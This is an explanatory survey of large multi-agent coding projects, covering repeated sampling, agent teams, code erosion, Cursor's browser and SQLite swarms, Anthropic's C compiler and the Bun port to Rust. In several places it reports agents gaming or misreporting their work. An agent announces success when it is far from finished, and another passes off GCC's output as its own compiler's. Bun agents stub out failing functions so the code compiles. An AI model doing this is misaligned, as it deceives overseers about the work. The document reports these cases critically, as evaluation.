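Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how coverage grows with the number of independent attempts at a whole repository. Cost is a likely reason. At $3.81 per attempt, 250 attempts at each of the 200 programs in ProgramBench would cost about $190,000, roughly 350 times as much as Brown and colleagues' 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite. If success means passing every test, coverage might also stay near zero over many attempts, since nine models attempted all the programs and none passed every test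 on any of them.

Best-of-n can still work with partial scores. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an existing method's first attempt at a repository passed 86% of the functional checks, its second 63% and its third 79%. Keeping the best of the three protects against the bad attempts, but here the result is no better than the first attempt alone.

Their own system, LiveCoder, keeps the best repository so far and gives the model notes on what succeeded and failed in earlier attempts. For the tool that hides text in images, the notes include instructions to save only PNG files, keep the encoding and decoding code separate from the command-line interface, and leave the interface between encoder and decoder unchanged. The second attempt in this example reached 92%.

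Pan and colleagues report that LiveCoder raised functional scores by up to 22.9 percentage points on RAL-Bench, another repository-generation benchmark. The cost per attempt fell by up to 53.6% between the first attempt and the fourth, partly because the system can reuse a finished repository instead of writing a new one. Both figures are the best among several models. LiveCoder needs a functional score after every attempt, so it depends on good tests as much as best-of-n does. But it uses the results to choose a structure for the next attempt, which is planning based on how earlier choices turned out.

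A comparison from a related task also favours learning from earlier attempts. *Mastermind* (2026) had GPT-5.5 reproduce security vulnerabilities in large repositories. Independent attempts solved 63% of 200 tasks, while the same number of attempts solved 77% when feedback from each was passed to the next. The independent attempts increasingly repeated similar ideas. The task involves triggering a fault in existing code, so it may be a poor guide to writing new repositories.

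### Teams of agents with and without planners

A group of agents can also share a single attempt. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) at Cohere Labs, the AI company Cohere's research group, studied such teams in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*. A lead agent hands out parts of the work and combines the results, and each worker sees only its own part. The researchers told the lead to use workers for planning, writing code, checking it, or all three, and the lead did the remaining work itself.

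On ProgramBench, teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much. Samway and colleagues compared the arrangements by the efficiency

η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo),

where R is the mean score and C the total cost, so η is the number of points gained for each unit of extra spending. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, planning workers gained 3.8 points per extra $100. Using workers in all three stages gained 1.4 points per $100, and no other arrangement gained more than 2.4. A team with only planning workers matched the score of one with workers in every stage at half the cost.

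Planning was also the only stage where cheaper workers were worth using. When Sol led planners running the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the team achieved 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code instead, the team scored lower than Sol working alone. A strong lead can easily ignore bad advice, but the team has to find and repair bad code before the rest of the program works.

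Larger teams showed the same difference. Going from 2 to 16 planners raised the gain over a single agent from 3.2% to 7.1%, but extra coders stopped helping after four. The coders rarely edited the same file, so their changes seldom conflicted, but they divided the program into more files, which the lead then had to fit together. Each team size had only one run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

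"Planning" in this study includes finding out what the program does, as well as design. A ProgramBench agent has no source code, so it must learn the program's behavior by running it with different options. Sixteen workers can try many more options than one, and much of their value may come from what they learn about the program. On Commit0-Lite, where the agent receives the file layout, empty functions and the tests, workers were most useful for writing code. This result fits the idea that planning helps most when the agent isn't given a plan, although Commit0-Lite has only 16 libraries and current models have nearly mastered it.

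The main experiments compare a team with one attempt by a single agent. For the price of a team, the same agent could make three to seven independent attempts, and tests against the original program could select the best. The study doesn't make that comparison, so it shows where to use extra agents within a team, but not whether a team does better than repeated sampling at the same price.

### Code that passes its tests and becomes harder to extend

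In one SlopCodeBench problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific code throughout the tool can pass all the first-stage tests and then have to rewrite much of the tool in the second stage. Sampling a hundred versions of the first stage would not help, because its tests don't measure how easy a version is to extend.

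Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 such problems with 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent continues from its own code and sees only the new requirements, not the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 did best. Its code passed the tests for the new features at 55 stages, but it also passed the tests from earlier stages at only 29 of those.

To measure changes that the tests miss, the researchers give each function f the mass

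mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f).

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity, or the number of independent paths through it, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and nine functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have a mass of 20 each, so erosion is 200/380, or 53%.

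Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages by adding nearly identical branches for each new option. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, rose in 75.5% of attempts. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

Human projects showed the same tendency more weakly. Erosion averaged 0.34 across 473 Python repositories, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code, and rose over time in 53% of the repositories. The human repositories include large frameworks and the agents wrote small tools, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. The steady rise in erosion within the agents' attempts is better evidence of decline.

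Whether erosion causes later failures is less clear. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the beginning of a problem to the end. The code may have become harder to change, but the later features may simply have been more difficult.

Orlanski and colleagues also tested a prompt that required a written plan before any code.

| Model | Stages passed, no plan | Stages passed, plan first | Erosion, no plan | Erosion, plan first |
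|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 8.2% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 9.7% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 8.2% | 0.49 | 0.29 |

When the models planned first, they wrote better-structured code, but it passed fewer stages. The figures without a plan come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop. With a plan, all three models passed the core-feature tests in a slightly larger share of stages, so the planned programs mostly lost points on tests of error handling, unusual inputs or features from earlier stages. Cleaner structure might help only on problems with more than eight stages, the length of the longest ones tested. A system that kept whichever version passed the most tests would have chosen the code written without a plan.

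## Cursor's browser and SQLite projects: hundreds of agents with and without planners

The teams in the Cohere study had at most 16 workers. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, announced that hundreds of coding agents had written a web browser together. In July it used a redesigned system to rebuild the database SQLite. In both projects all the agents worked on parts of the same program, so the results depended on how well they divided the work.

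### Agents of equal status

Cursor engineer Wilson Lin started the browser as a side project in November 2025. As Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan of a browser engine and then kept telling it to continue. The model lost track of the work and often announced success when it was far from finished. Lin then had an agent map out the major tasks and their dependencies, and he started other agents on them by hand. These agents got more done, but the results were not much better, because the agents could not communicate with one another.

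According to Lin's earlier post, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the team first thought that planning ahead would be too rigid, so they gave all the agents equal status and a shared file that listed who was doing what. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file so that no other agent could change it. Many agents kept the lock too long or never released it, and some changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, so 85% to 90% of their capacity was lost, mostly to waiting.

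The team then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file, and a write failed only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took charge of a complete feature. Twenty agents that each improve a small part of a browser may never produce a working one. Independent sampling doesn't have this problem, because every sample is an attempt at the whole task.

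### Recursive planners

Next, the team gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for completing it, workers did the individual tasks, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker, and a plan made entirely in advance couldn't adapt to problems the workers discovered. The team therefore combined the planner and the executor into one agent that could change its plan at any time. This agent paused at random, wrote code itself, would not create more than a few tasks, and declared the project finished too early. Lin thinks this happened because the agent had too many duties.

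The final design has several levels of planners. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can hand over a part, such as CSS (the language that describes a web page's appearance), to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. A worker completes one task in its own copy of the code, then reports its results, concerns and unexpected findings to the planner that requested the task. The planner uses this report to set further tasks, so planning continues throughout the project.

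Lin's January post and Fortune (2026) both describe a judge as part of the system. In his later, more detailed account, Lin writes that the team had removed the judge before reaching the final design. They also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

In January, Lin showed Willison part of the system for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). After 46 hours, it had nine planners working on CSS, with 232 tasks finished and 111 in progress. One planner handled matching style rules to page elements, and another handled parsing style sheets. Lin's team made the broadest division of the work themselves, splitting the browser into several work streams, each with its own instructions and a machine that ran about 300 agents. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once.

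Lin makes a good case that someone has to be responsible for the larger parts, but his account isn't a controlled comparison. He doesn't report how many features each design completed, and the team changed models and instructions during the project.

### How long the project took and how much code it produced

Lin wrote in January that the agents worked for close to a week, while The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* mentions both "nearly a week" and "several weeks". Lin's answers to Willison account for both figures, since the longest continuous run lasted about a week and the research project took about three weeks, not counting the side project that preceded it.

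The reported sizes of the codebase differ by a factor of three. Lin wrote of more than a million lines in 1,000 files. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, claimed three million lines, according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, which summarises an article in The Register. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying 1.3 million. Buntz also reports that the repository contained 3.16 million lines of Rust, including copied third-party code, test data and the agents' working notes. Truell probably counted this material.

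### Whether the browser worked

Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the published code did not compile. The compiler stopped with 34 errors, and the project's automatic checks were failing. Embedding-shapes could not find a commit (a saved change) among the latest 100 that compiled cleanly.

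Lin replied on the discussion site Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that he had published a newer version that fixed the build. He wrote that the system could occasionally leave the code incomplete but did converge. In a 19 January post, also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison described compiling the new version and using it to open Google's home page and his own blog. Both pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button.

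The team had accepted some broken code on purpose. When they required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another. They therefore allowed small errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady. The failed builds show that the system didn't use even the compiler as a strict filter. But the code may still have compiled at other times, since 100 commits represent only six minutes of work at the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour.

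The agents could also check their work against copies of the official web standards, and for a time they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. These checks helped them revise the program, but not choose between complete browsers.

Truell had called the rendering engine "from-scratch", with its own HTML parsing and JavaScript engine. Another Hacker News user, nindalf, found html5ever and cssparser, which belong to the browser engine Servo, among the browser's listed libraries, along with rquickjs, which connects a program to the JavaScript engine QuickJS. nindalf concluded that the browser was just Servo "with extra steps".

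This conclusion goes too far. A commenter in the discussion with Lin (wilsonzlin) wrote that the browser used Servo's code only to split HTML into its basic units, match CSS selectors and provide some low-level structures. The Taffy library handled two methods of page layout. According to Lin, the agents were writing the other layout methods, the text and painting systems, and a JavaScript engine. That engine was unfinished, and one agent had switched JavaScript off. Another had added QuickJS to avoid waiting for the new engine. Lin agreed that the agents could have written some of the borrowed parts, and said that his instructions had never specified which libraries to avoid.

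Reviewers criticized the browser's structure. Software Improvement Group, a consultancy, rates programs from one to five stars against more than 30,000 others (*Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human*, 2026). Buntz reports that the browser received 1.3 for maintainability, in the bottom 5%, and 2.1 for architecture. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, called it "a uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. Lin acknowledges that the architecture of the team's first, simple browser could not grow into that of a full browser, and blames the initial specification. The planners had kept hundreds of agents busy with few conflicts, but dividing work in a way that avoids conflicts can still produce a poorly structured program.

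A much smaller project reproduced some of the result. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes directed a single coding agent for three days and produced a browser that displays HTML and CSS. It has 20,000 lines of code and uses no outside Rust libraries, though it relies on the operating system to draw text and images. Cursor's browser was meant to do far more, but Willison had expected even a basic browser to require an elaborate system of agents and millions of lines of code, and he concluded that it didn't. A person steered the agent and did the planning that the swarm had left to planner agents.

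### Rebuilding SQLite

For the July experiment, the team chose a task that the browser system had struggled with. Lin explains in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the agents had to write a version of SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual. SQLite stores data in tables and answers queries in the language SQL. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, a working copy or the internet.

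The team measured progress with sqllogictest, a suite from the SQLite project with millions of queries and their correct results. They didn't tell the agents about the suite. After each run, they also checked the code for cheating and for signs that the agents had developed only the parts the tests cover.

The old and new systems used the same models and had the same amount of time. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every configuration of the new system later reached 100%, but Lin does not say how long that took. The costs in the following table come from Cursor's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

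| Planner | Worker | New system | Old system | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 73–85% after 4 hours, later 100% | 11–77% after 4 hours | $10,565 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 80% after 4 hours, later 100% | Paused before 2 hours | $1,928 |
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | 73–85% after 4 hours, later 100% | 97% in the end | $1,339 |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | About 67% after 1 hour, later 100% | 100% in the end | $2,234 |

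The experiment compares two ways of keeping many planners and workers from undoing one another's work. Both systems had planners and workers, so it doesn't compare planning with no planning.

### Split-brain design

Lin calls the old system's biggest coordination failure "split-brain design", in which two planners that have no information about each other implement the same idea differently in different parts of the program.

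Suppose one planner handles sorting query results and another handles indexes, which speed up searches. Both need a rule for whether the number 10 comes before the text "9". If their workers write different rules, each part can pass its own tests, but the finished database may return the same rows in a different order depending on whether it uses an index.

More workers would make this worse because they would write more code that depends on each of the two rules, and somebody would have to change all the code built on the wrong one. More planners also create more chances for such a clash. Ten planners form 45 pairs that could settle the same question differently, and a hundred form 4,950. Different rules do no harm in independent sampling, where the system keeps one program and discards the other, but in a shared program both rules remain until an agent notices the conflict.

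Cursor did not vary the number of agents, so it did not measure this effect directly. The old Grok 4.5 run fits the explanation, though. It split the database into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, while the new run had nine packages early on and never added another.

The old run also made 68,000 commits in its first two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one. By the time the team paused it, it had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, which occur when agents make incompatible changes to the same file, and the rate was rising. A single file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 of these conflicts. The new run had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and at most 47 in any one file. It made only about one commit every seven seconds, although Cursor had built a version control system (software that records and merges changes) that could handle around 1,000 a second.

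### How the new system coordinates its agents

Cursor dealt with split-brain design mainly by instructing planners to make the design decisions themselves before delegating, and to make sure that no two delegated tasks settle the same question.

Two planners that knew about each other could still disagree and keep reversing each other's changes. Agents therefore record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to its document. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them and the references show which code has to change.

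Workers handled merge conflicts badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. In the new system, a separate agent resolves the conflict for both sides. Workers can also report a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks changes to it until an outside agent splits it into smaller files.

Agents were also reluctant to change central code, even when a change was clearly necessary. The new system lets an agent make such a change outside its own task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old version then no longer compiles, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt their work. This lets agents revise an early design decision after many files depend on it.

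Finally, Cursor added reviewers, some of which saw the worker's full record while others saw only the code. It also gave every agent a short guide that the agents maintain. Lin suspects the reviews contributed a great deal to the quality of the runs. Because the team made all these changes together, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better planning and how much from reviews, merging or the new version control system.

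The sizes of the databases suggest that better coordination also prevented much duplicate work. With Fable 5 as planner, both systems eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of engine code and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8, the old system wrote 19,013 lines and passed 97% of the tests, while the new one wrote 4,645 and passed them all. A test-based filter would have rated the two Fable databases as equal, although one was more than six times as long.

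### Strong planners and cheaper workers

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and more than 90% in most, so the price of the worker model largely determined the total cost. In the GPT-5.5 run, the workers cost $9,373 and the remaining $1,192 went to planning. In the run with Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5, the workers cost $411 and planning cost $928, so nearly all of the saving came from the workers.

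Lin argues that only a few moments in a large project require the strongest models, mainly the initial division of the work and the key design decisions. After that, cheaper models can follow detailed instructions.

Samway and colleagues found the opposite in their smaller teams, where cheaper models were useful as planners but lowered the score when they wrote the code. The results may be compatible, because Cursor's cheaper worker is not necessarily much weaker. According to The Decoder, Composer 2.5 matches GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on benchmarks. Cursor's system also had reviewers to catch the workers' mistakes.

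The two runs with Composer workers suggest that the amount of planning also matters. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few planning tokens that its share of the bill was slightly smaller. Its workers used several times as many tokens, and the whole run cost $895 more. Perhaps the shorter plans left the workers more to figure out. Lin reports only one run for each combination, so the difference could also be due to chance.

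### The reliability of the SQLite scores

Cursor designed, ran and graded this test of its own product. It also had a commercial interest in two of the models. Cursor makes Composer, and SpaceX, which had recently bought Cursor, makes Grok 4.5. Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our cost-efficient frontier model". The three cheapest configurations all used one of these two models.

The team had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol as the strongest model but dropped it because it fell into "runaway spirals" and they had no time to adapt the prompts. The new system's better results therefore may not carry over to a new model without further work.

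Outsiders cannot inspect the databases behind the four scores, because the code Cursor published comes from another run, which used only Opus 4.8 and which the team graded informally. Without that code, they cannot tell why 4,645 lines of engine code were enough for an 835-page manual, at fewer than six lines per page. The count may leave out supporting code, or the database may lack features that sqllogictest doesn't check. The suite compares query results, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the database is fast or that its data survives a crash.

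SQLite is also an unusually favourable choice. Few projects begin with 835 pages detailing how the finished program should behave. SQLite's source code and tests are also public, so they were very likely in the models' training data, and cutting off internet access doesn't remove what the models learned from them.

Other people had already used agents for similar projects. *building sqlite with a small swarm* (Kyars, 2026) reports 18,650 lines of Rust written over three days in February. VibeSQL's documentation also claims 100% on sqllogictest, with more than 215,000 lines, for a database that its developer describes as entirely AI-generated. Very different designs can therefore get a perfect score on the suite.

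### Parallel work and repeated sampling

Although these projects used thousands of agents, the SQLite runs were not massive sampling, because each produced one database instead of many complete versions for a filter to choose from. Cursor used sqllogictest to grade that database, not to select it. PlanSearch turned hundreds of alternative plans into programs for one contest problem, whereas Cursor's planners developed and revised a single plan.

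For the price of the GPT-5.5 run, Cursor could have used best-of-n, building seven databases with Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 and keeping the best one. It could have ranked them by their sqllogictest scores at the four-hour mark. Once all seven had reached 100%, to choose among them Cursor would have had to judge their structure or test features that the suite leaves out.

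## Anthropic's C compiler and the Bun port: large programs guided by existing tests

Cursor added planners because agents of equal status avoided the difficult parts of its browser. In February 2026, a month after Cursor announced the browser, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini reported that 16 agents had written a C compiler without a planner. Willison called the project Anthropic's version of Cursor's browser. The agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, using Claude Opus 4.6 in nearly 2,000 sessions that cost just under $20,000 in total.

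That May, Jarred Sumner, who also works at Anthropic, used up to 64 agents at once to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. People had already written large test suites for both projects, but Bun also had a finished design.

### Locks, tests and merges

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple system. A script starts a Claude session, waits for it to end and starts another, forever. The prompt tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the compiler is perfect. Within a session, the agent goes through these steps:

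1. It claims a task by adding a text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version control system makes the second one choose another.
2. It works on the task in its own copy of the code.
3. It merges the other agents' changes with its own, uploads the result and deletes the text file.

Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them. A forgotten lock in Carlini's system blocks only one task, unlike the single lock that Cursor's first agents shared.

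Carlini provided no other way for the agents to communicate, and each session started with no memory of earlier ones. He therefore told the agents to maintain progress files and detailed descriptions of the code. Agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem.

Carlini collected existing compiler test suites and wrote scripts to build open-source programs. These tests made many problems obvious. While hundreds of independent tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to make it compile a different small project, such as the database Redis.

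Carlini also adapted the tests to the agents' weaknesses. Long test reports fill up a model's context window, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest to a file. Agents would also spend hours running tests if left alone, so a fast option ran only a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so that an agent could tell whether its last change had broken something.

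### GCC as a reference for the Linux kernel

The agents got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, where sixteen agents did no better than one. Compiling the kernel is one huge task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, which already builds the kernel correctly. A C compiler translates each source file separately and a linker joins the results, so one kernel can contain files from two compilers. Carlini's new test compiled a random selection of the files with Claude's compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

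Suppose the kernel has 3,000 files and Claude's compiler gets 30 of them wrong. A random 5% of the files, or 150, contains 1.5 bad ones on average. If there is only one, repeatedly halving the set finds it in about eight builds. Two agents with different random selections have a 7% chance of sharing any bad file, so they will usually fix different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed a further search to find these pairs.

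A reference program used to check another program is called an oracle. Here, GCC only had to supply working parts of the kernel. Matching its machine code would have been a poor standard, because two compilers can correctly translate the same file in different ways. The filter was whether the whole kernel worked, and Carlini used GCC to divide that one result into separate tasks.

Testing a compiler by building the Linux kernel with it misses any error that doesn't stop the kernel from working. *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler*, a discussion started by modeless, includes a comment from an engineer who had spent nearly a decade getting another compiler, Clang, to build Linux. The engineer treated building the kernel, booting it and generating correct code as separate milestones.

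GCC has bugs too. *GapForge* (2026) describes a tool that writes programs to expose compiler bugs, compiles each one at four optimisation levels, and checks whether the results behave differently. It found four cases in which a compiler silently produced wrong code, one in GCC and three in LLVM, the compiler framework that Clang uses. Such rare bugs hardly matter when GCC compiles a kernel it is known to build correctly, but they would matter more if the agents treated every difference from GCC as a mistake.

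An agent with access to GCC can also use it to avoid the task. In a talk published by AI Engineer about SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of hours-long tasks, the speaker describes an agent that tried to pass off GCC's work as that of its own C compiler. The speaker warns that a long session gives an agent time to look for weaknesses in the tests. *SpecBench* (2026) has a C compiler task with 46 visible tests and 299 hidden ones, which makes it harder for an agent to pass by fitting its program to the tests it can see.

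### What the compiler could and could not do

The finished compiler built a bootable Linux 6.9 for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests" of difficult cases.

The compiler couldn't build the x86 Linux kernel without help. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows at most 32 kilobytes of code for this stage. The compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part, which Carlini describes as cheating. The size limit gave the agents a clear and reliable test, but they couldn't write a compiler that met it. The compiler's assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were also unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration.

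An outside test, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC*, compared Claude's compiler with GCC on identical virtual machines. According to daily.dev's summary, Claude's compiler translated all 2,844 kernel files without errors, but linking them failed. This conflicts with Carlini's report of a bootable kernel, though a different version or configuration could explain the discrepancy.

SQLite gave correct results when built with Anthropic's compiler, but it ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than when built with GCC. One reason was that the compiler kept moving values out of the processor's fast registers into slower memory. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found a much smaller gap on a small program that simulates a Turing machine, which ran 2.76 times slower than with GCC's usual optimisations and 12% faster than with none. That program is an exception to Carlini's earlier statement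 that the compiler's output was less efficient than even GCC's unoptimised code.

Carlini's tests could hardly have found some of the faults. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a Shape of Code post by someone who has written industrial compilers, reports that the compiler includes an optimisation to avoid computing the same value twice, but never applied it in the machine code the post examines. The programs still gave the right answers, so a test of their output would pass. daily.dev reports that the compiler produced identical code at every optimisation level, so GapForge's comparison between levels would find nothing wrong either.

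The compiler also accepted invalid programs, such as ones that define two functions with the same name in the same scope. Shape of Code suggests that the model learned from source code that compiles and therefore contains few such errors. Building existing open-source programs cannot expose this fault, because their code also contains few such errors.

### Regressions in growing programs

Near the end of the project, new features and bug fixes frequently caused regressions, meaning they broke features that already worked. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which automatically tests every change, and with stricter rules to keep changes that broke existing code out of the shared version. An agent that ran only a 10% sample of the tests had a one in ten chance of noticing a change that broke only one test.

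Suppose that each change, including each repair, breaks r existing features on average. Adding one feature then takes

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

changes in all. That is 1.1 changes if r is 0.1, two if it is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the repairs never catch up. Continuous integration keeps broken code out of the shared version, but the agent still has to find a change that passes the new test and all the old ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the remaining limitations, without full success, and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

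Agents have the same difficulty in controlled tests. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build a feature in 2 to 10 stages, each time starting from their own earlier code. Across 73 tasks, the agents succeeded at the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the complete feature worked in the final code only 28.5% of the time. *SWE-CI* (2026) tested agents on long-term maintenance. Most models avoided regressions in under a quarter of the runs, and only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Regressions became more frequent as the work went on, although for 11 of the 20 models each one tended to break a smaller share of the tests.

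*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 requests and used other models to classify the failures. Regressions caused 48% of the first failures in a chain, more than any other kind of error. In 89% of cases where an older test broke, that test covered something the agent had added earlier in the same chain. The agent no longer had the earlier conversation and had never seen the tests. Carlini's agents also started each session without the earlier conversation, but they could run the tests.

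A narrow fix can pass all current tests and still cause failures later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) gives an example from a Python scheduling module. The developers made it work under Python 3 by redefining some outdated names once for the whole module, while an agent changed only the lines that its coding task used. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. When the project later added code that relied on the developers' definitions, 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version.

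### How much planning the compiler needed

The compiler is good evidence that a large program doesn't always need a planner agent. But much of the planning took place elsewhere.

Chris Lattner, who started LLVM and Clang, examined the project's history in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and reports that the first major commit already contained the basic architecture, which follows the classic textbook sequence. The compiler splits the source into tokens, arranges them in a tree, converts the tree into an intermediate form that it can optimise, and then produces machine code. Later agents inherited this structure and had little reason to disagree about it. Cursor's planners, by contrast, could settle the same question differently because no agent had settled it first.

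Claude had encountered this architecture many times. Lattner points out that parts of the intermediate form use LLVM's names and writes that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust. Shape of Code searched for a selection of the comments in existing compilers and found no matches, so direct copying of those passages is unlikely, but Claude may still have adapted the code. The agents had no internet access, so Claude's knowledge of the architecture came from training.

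Carlini's design instructions were brief. He asked for an optimising compiler that was compatible with GCC and could support several types of processor, and he specified one property of the intermediate form, but he did not explain how to achieve any of this. The 32 source directories contain long descriptions that look like edited prompts. Carlini said he had told the agents to write such descriptions themselves. This contradicts the guess in Shape of Code, based partly on those descriptions, that people had described every interface between the phases in detail.

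Shape of Code also uses the kind of arithmetic behind Davis's forecast for AlphaCode. If each of the compiler's 351 files had a 90% chance of being right, all of them would almost never be right at once. But if the compiler were split into 32 separately tested phases, each phase would need only 13 attempts for a 99% chance of success. Carlini's agents kept repairing one compiler instead of regenerating its phases from scratch. They produced 140 million tokens for a 100,000-line program, or 1,400 tokens per line, so most of their output was reasoning, commands and code that they later replaced.

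Carlini planned mainly through the tests. He chose the order of the goals, from small test programs to complete projects to the kernel, and devised the comparison with GCC when the agents got stuck. He also gave some agents special duties, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design, so not every improvement began with a failed test.

Carlini had also given earlier Claude models the same project. Most of the Opus 4 models could barely write a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large project. This suggests that good tests were not enough without a capable model, although Carlini doesn't say how much the tests and the rest of the system changed between attempts.

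Lattner sees signs that the agents designed parts of the compiler to pass the tests instead of finding general solutions, and he expects the compiler to work less well on other programs. He also finds nothing new in its design. A fairer experiment on whether good tests can replace a central plan would use a type of program that has no standard architecture.

### Porting Bun

Bun's existing code served as the plan for its port from Zig to Rust. Anthropic acquired Bun in December 2025. Sumner, who created Bun, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that its 535,496 lines of Zig suffered from repeated memory errors, such as using memory after the program had released it. Rust's compiler rejects code with many of these errors. Sumner wanted the new code to look like a direct translation, with the same architecture and behaviour.

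Sumner still planned the translation carefully. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and recorded the results in a guide. Agents then examined every data field in the program to determine how long its memory had to remain available. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 automated workflows did the work over 11 days, with up to 64 agents running at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer noticed that the new code, which compiled without errors, would free a block of memory while another library was still using it.

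Bun's tests were no use at first because none of the translated code ran, so the guide and the reviewers had to keep the translation close to the original. The workflows then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one package at a time, got Bun's commands to start, and worked through the failing tests. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version.

Sumner mostly watched for recurring mistakes and changed the workflows instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full translation, agents were undoing one another's work with version control commands, so he banned those commands. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped a few hours later.

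Two days after the first full run of the automatic tests, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May, every test passed on all six platforms. The Debian Linux run alone made almost 1.4 million checks, and Sumner reports that the agents neither skipped nor deleted any tests.

| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Rust code | About 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines by July |
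| Agents at once | 16 | Up to about 64 |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Source of the design | The model's knowledge of compilers and brief instructions | The Zig code and a translation guide |
| Main checks | Compiler test suites, open-source programs and GCC | Bun's test suite, the Rust compiler and reviewer agents |

Both programs cost roughly 20 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year for the port.

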